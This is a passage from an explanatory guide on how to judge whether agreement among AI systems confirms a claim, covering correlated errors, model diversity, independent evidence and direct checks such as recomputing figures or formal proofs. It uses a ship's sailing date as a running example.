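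Agreement between AI systems is stronger evidence when a question has many possible wrong answers. Two systems independently arriving at 48,317 is better evidence than two both answering "yes". In *FORUM* (2026), models had to find the object in a picture that matched a description. An answer that only one model gave was right 31% of the time, versus 60% when two models agreed and 85% when three did. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports almost no shared error on competition mathematics problems, where wrong answers vary widely, but much more on a multiple-choice test with ten options.

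Choosing less similar models also helps a little. Tieman and Markou estimated how many patterns two models' writing shared by measuring how well a program could compress the texts together. On a scale where 0 is chance, shared failures averaged 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 for the pairs that wrote least alike. But a very different model may be a worse one. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, small open models made errors almost unrelated to those of the leading models, but were right only about 66% of the time. Adding five of them to a panel of six leading models raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% that GPT, Claude and Grok reached by themselves.

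Agreement between AI systems is more likely to count as confirmation if they examine different evidence. If one system reads the port's notices and another examines pictures from the camera on the quay, an old timetable in the notices can mislead only the first. Both could still make the same mistake in reasoning, such as assuming that a ship with its engines running is about to leave. The grader should therefore record what each system examined.

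### What would justify a 1

A primary document can justify a credibility grade of 1 if a person opens it and the first AI system didn't rely on it. If the system took a sailing date from the port's notice, that notice can't confirm the date, but the shipping line's own order could.

A grader can check a claim that follows from figures by redoing the calculation. If a system says that the *Marisol* can cover 1,440 nautical miles in five days at 12 knots, then 12 × 24 × 5 = 1,440 confirms the arithmetic, but the grader needs separate evidence that the ship can keep up 12 knots. A mathematical theorem can be checked by writing a formal proof and running it through a proof checker, a program that tests each step against fixed rules. A person still has to make sure that the formal statement means the same as the original claim, because a valid proof of a slightly different theorem doesn't confirm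 that claim.

The remaining option is a measurement or observation that no model produced or interpreted. An officer who goes to the quay on Thursday and watches a fuel barge pump oil into the *Marisol* can give a 1 to a system's claim that the ship is refuelling. The claim that the ship will sail on Friday would still be a 2 until someone obtains the order.
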